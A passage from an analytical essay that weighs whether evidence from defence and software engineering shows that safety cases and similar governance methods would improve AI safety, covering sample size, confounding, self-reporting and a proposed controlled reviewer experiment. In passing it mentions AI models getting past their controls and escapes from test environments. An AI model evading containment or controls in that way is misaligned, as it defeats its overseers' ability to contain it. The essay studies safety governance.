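Researchers would also need a lot of data. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of serious accidents, from one per 100 company-years to one per 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with safety cases and as many without. With ten AI companies in each group, the study would take about 470 years, and ten times as long if accidents were ten times rarer.

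Researchers can gather evidence sooner by counting less serious events, such as filter failures or models that get past their controls. This helps only if those events have the same causes as the serious ones. For example, a company that reduces accidental leaks of harmless data may be no better protected against a skilled attacker.

### Why a correlation can mislead

A method can be very strongly correlated with success without having any effect on it, because well-run companies tend to use more methods and to succeed more often. The table shows 100 invented projects, half of them in well-run companies. Well-run companies use the method in 80% of their projects and badly run companies in 20%.

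| | Projects using the method | Of these, successful | Projects not using it | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Badly run companies | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All companies | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

In this invented example, the method makes no difference within each kind of company. Yet across all companies, projects that use it succeed almost twice as often, and gamma is 0.47, close to the 0.49 that Elm and Goldenson found for systems engineering. A gamma of this size is therefore not enough by itself to show that a method makes projects succeed. Elm and Goldenson's result may still have a different explanation, and the example assumes a large difference between good and bad companies.

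Elm and Goldenson asked about prior experience and found that more experienced organisations and teams performed better (gamma = 0.36). They broke down the systems engineering results by project difficulty but not by organisations' experience. A breakdown by experience would have partly tested this explanation.

Cause and effect can also run the other way. A team whose project is going well has time to finish its documents, while a team running three months late may abandon them. A survey that measures documentation and outcomes at the same time cannot show which came first. To find out, researchers could assess the documents early and the outcome at the end, or randomly assign teams to use a method.

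Self-reporting is another problem, because a manager who is proud of a project may rate both its paperwork and its result highly. De Bakker interviewed four people involved in installing a new software system at a food company, and all four considered the project a success. Yet the company had dropped some functions, and some users had gone back to sending faxes. "We have regressed 10 years," users said. Zwikael, Pathak and colleagues, in *The moderating effect of risk on the relationship between planning and success*, used 183 pairs of managers and supervisors, which lets researchers have one person rate the plan and the other rate success. This is better, although a supervisor may know mostly what the manager has chosen to report.

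For AI safety, the choice of outcome may be an even greater problem. Elm and Goldenson's score rewards a project for meeting its budget, schedule and technical requirements, so a method could raise the score without making projects safer. Safety measures can also lower the score. OpenAI's two-week pause in training would have counted as a delay, however much danger it prevented, and a company that skipped the pause and was lucky would have scored higher.

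### From defence contracts to AI models

Anyone who cites this research in favour of using the same methods for AI relies on several premises:

1. The methods caused the better results.
2. The results that improved matter for safety.
3. The methods work for reasons that also apply to AI.
4. AI companies would use them under similar conditions.

The first premise has some support. The experiment with 53 groups suggests that discussing risks improves results, and the surveys are consistent with a benefit from requirements and verification. The second premise is the weakest, because none of the outcome studies above counted accidents. A link between project results and safety is still plausible, since a team that misunderstands its requirements can produce something both late and dangerous.

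Of the reasons relevant to the third premise, coordination probably carries over best, since a written requirement can give people a shared goal whether they are building a radar or a filter. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's jailbreak protections is a single example of this in AI. In de Bakker's interviews at the food company, people said that assigning each risk to someone had the strongest influence because it prompted that person to act, and neither this benefit nor coordination depends on insight into the model.

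The benefit of finding gaps early should partly carry over to AI. Writing out an argument can expose gaps to reviewers, as it did when METR examined Anthropic's reports, but reviewers can find only the gaps they can recognise. An engineer reading the plans of an oil platform knows that a long pipe should have a shutdown valve, but no one has an equally reliable list of what should be inside a safe model.

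Older industries also benefit from known failure modes. De Bakker describes an approach in which organisations study the causes of past failures and use them as a checklist for the next project. This approach assumes that projects are similar enough for the lessons to apply. That assumption is reasonable for the tenth installation of the same accounting software and for the ordinary parts of an AI company's work, such as protecting passwords, but less reasonable for a new model that may have abilities earlier models lacked.

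The pace of change in AI makes this worse. A military contractor may work for years on one product, with a formal process for changing its requirements, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months. Version control and automatic retesting become more valuable when models change this quickly, but a document that takes six months to prepare may describe a model that is no longer in use.

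The biggest difference is in feedback. A project manager finds out within months that a badly worded requirement has caused a delay, and can write the next one better. If an AI company sets its filter's permitted failure rate a hundred times too high, years may pass without an attack, and its staff may conclude that they chose well. The company can learn about containment from incidents such as the escapes from OpenAI's test environments, but it can't learn from them whether it has correctly estimated the number of would-be terrorists.

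The fourth premise concerns incentives. Most of the projects in Elm and Goldenson's survey were done under contract for the US Department of Defense, so an outside customer had its own reasons to care whether the product met the requirements. A frontier AI company usually writes its own safety requirements and judges whether it has met them, and the people a biological attack would harm are not party to any contract. Requirements may have worked in defence partly because someone else could enforce them. If so, AI companies will benefit less from similar documents if they have no outside customer to enforce them.

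The survey found the strongest relationships in the most challenging projects. Even if AI is more challenging than any of them, expecting a still stronger relationship there would extend the trend well beyond the data. The hard projects in the survey were large, changeable or unfamiliar, but engineers could usually still state what the product should do and test whether it did. Results also differed between kinds of conventional engineering. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering* (Goldenson and Elm, 2014) compared the defence projects in the same survey with the others and found significant differences both in how much systems engineering the projects did and in how effective it was. Only about a fifth of the projects were outside defence, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason for caution about the much bigger step to AI.

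### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of any of these methods in AI governance. The direct evidence consists of accounts by people who worked on the policies, outside reviews of a few documents, audits of what companies promise, and simulations of individual controls. None of it compares AI companies or teams that used a method with similar ones that didn't.

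Without waiting for accidents, researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. They could write a realistic package of evidence about a fictional model and plant ten serious faults in it, such as a test of the wrong version or an assumption that contradicts the access records. They would then randomly split qualified reviewers into two equal groups, give one group the evidence as a safety case and the other the same evidence as ordinary reports, and count how many faults each reviewer found in a day. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of about two faults, about 17 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two faults.

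Researchers could test assumption records and premortems in the same way, and add a second stage in which reviewers decide whether to release the model. This stage matters because the game developers found plenty of problems but mostly kept their complicated designs. A laboratory study would still leave out the commercial pressure of a real release, when a delay may cost the company millions and the person deciding may own its shares.
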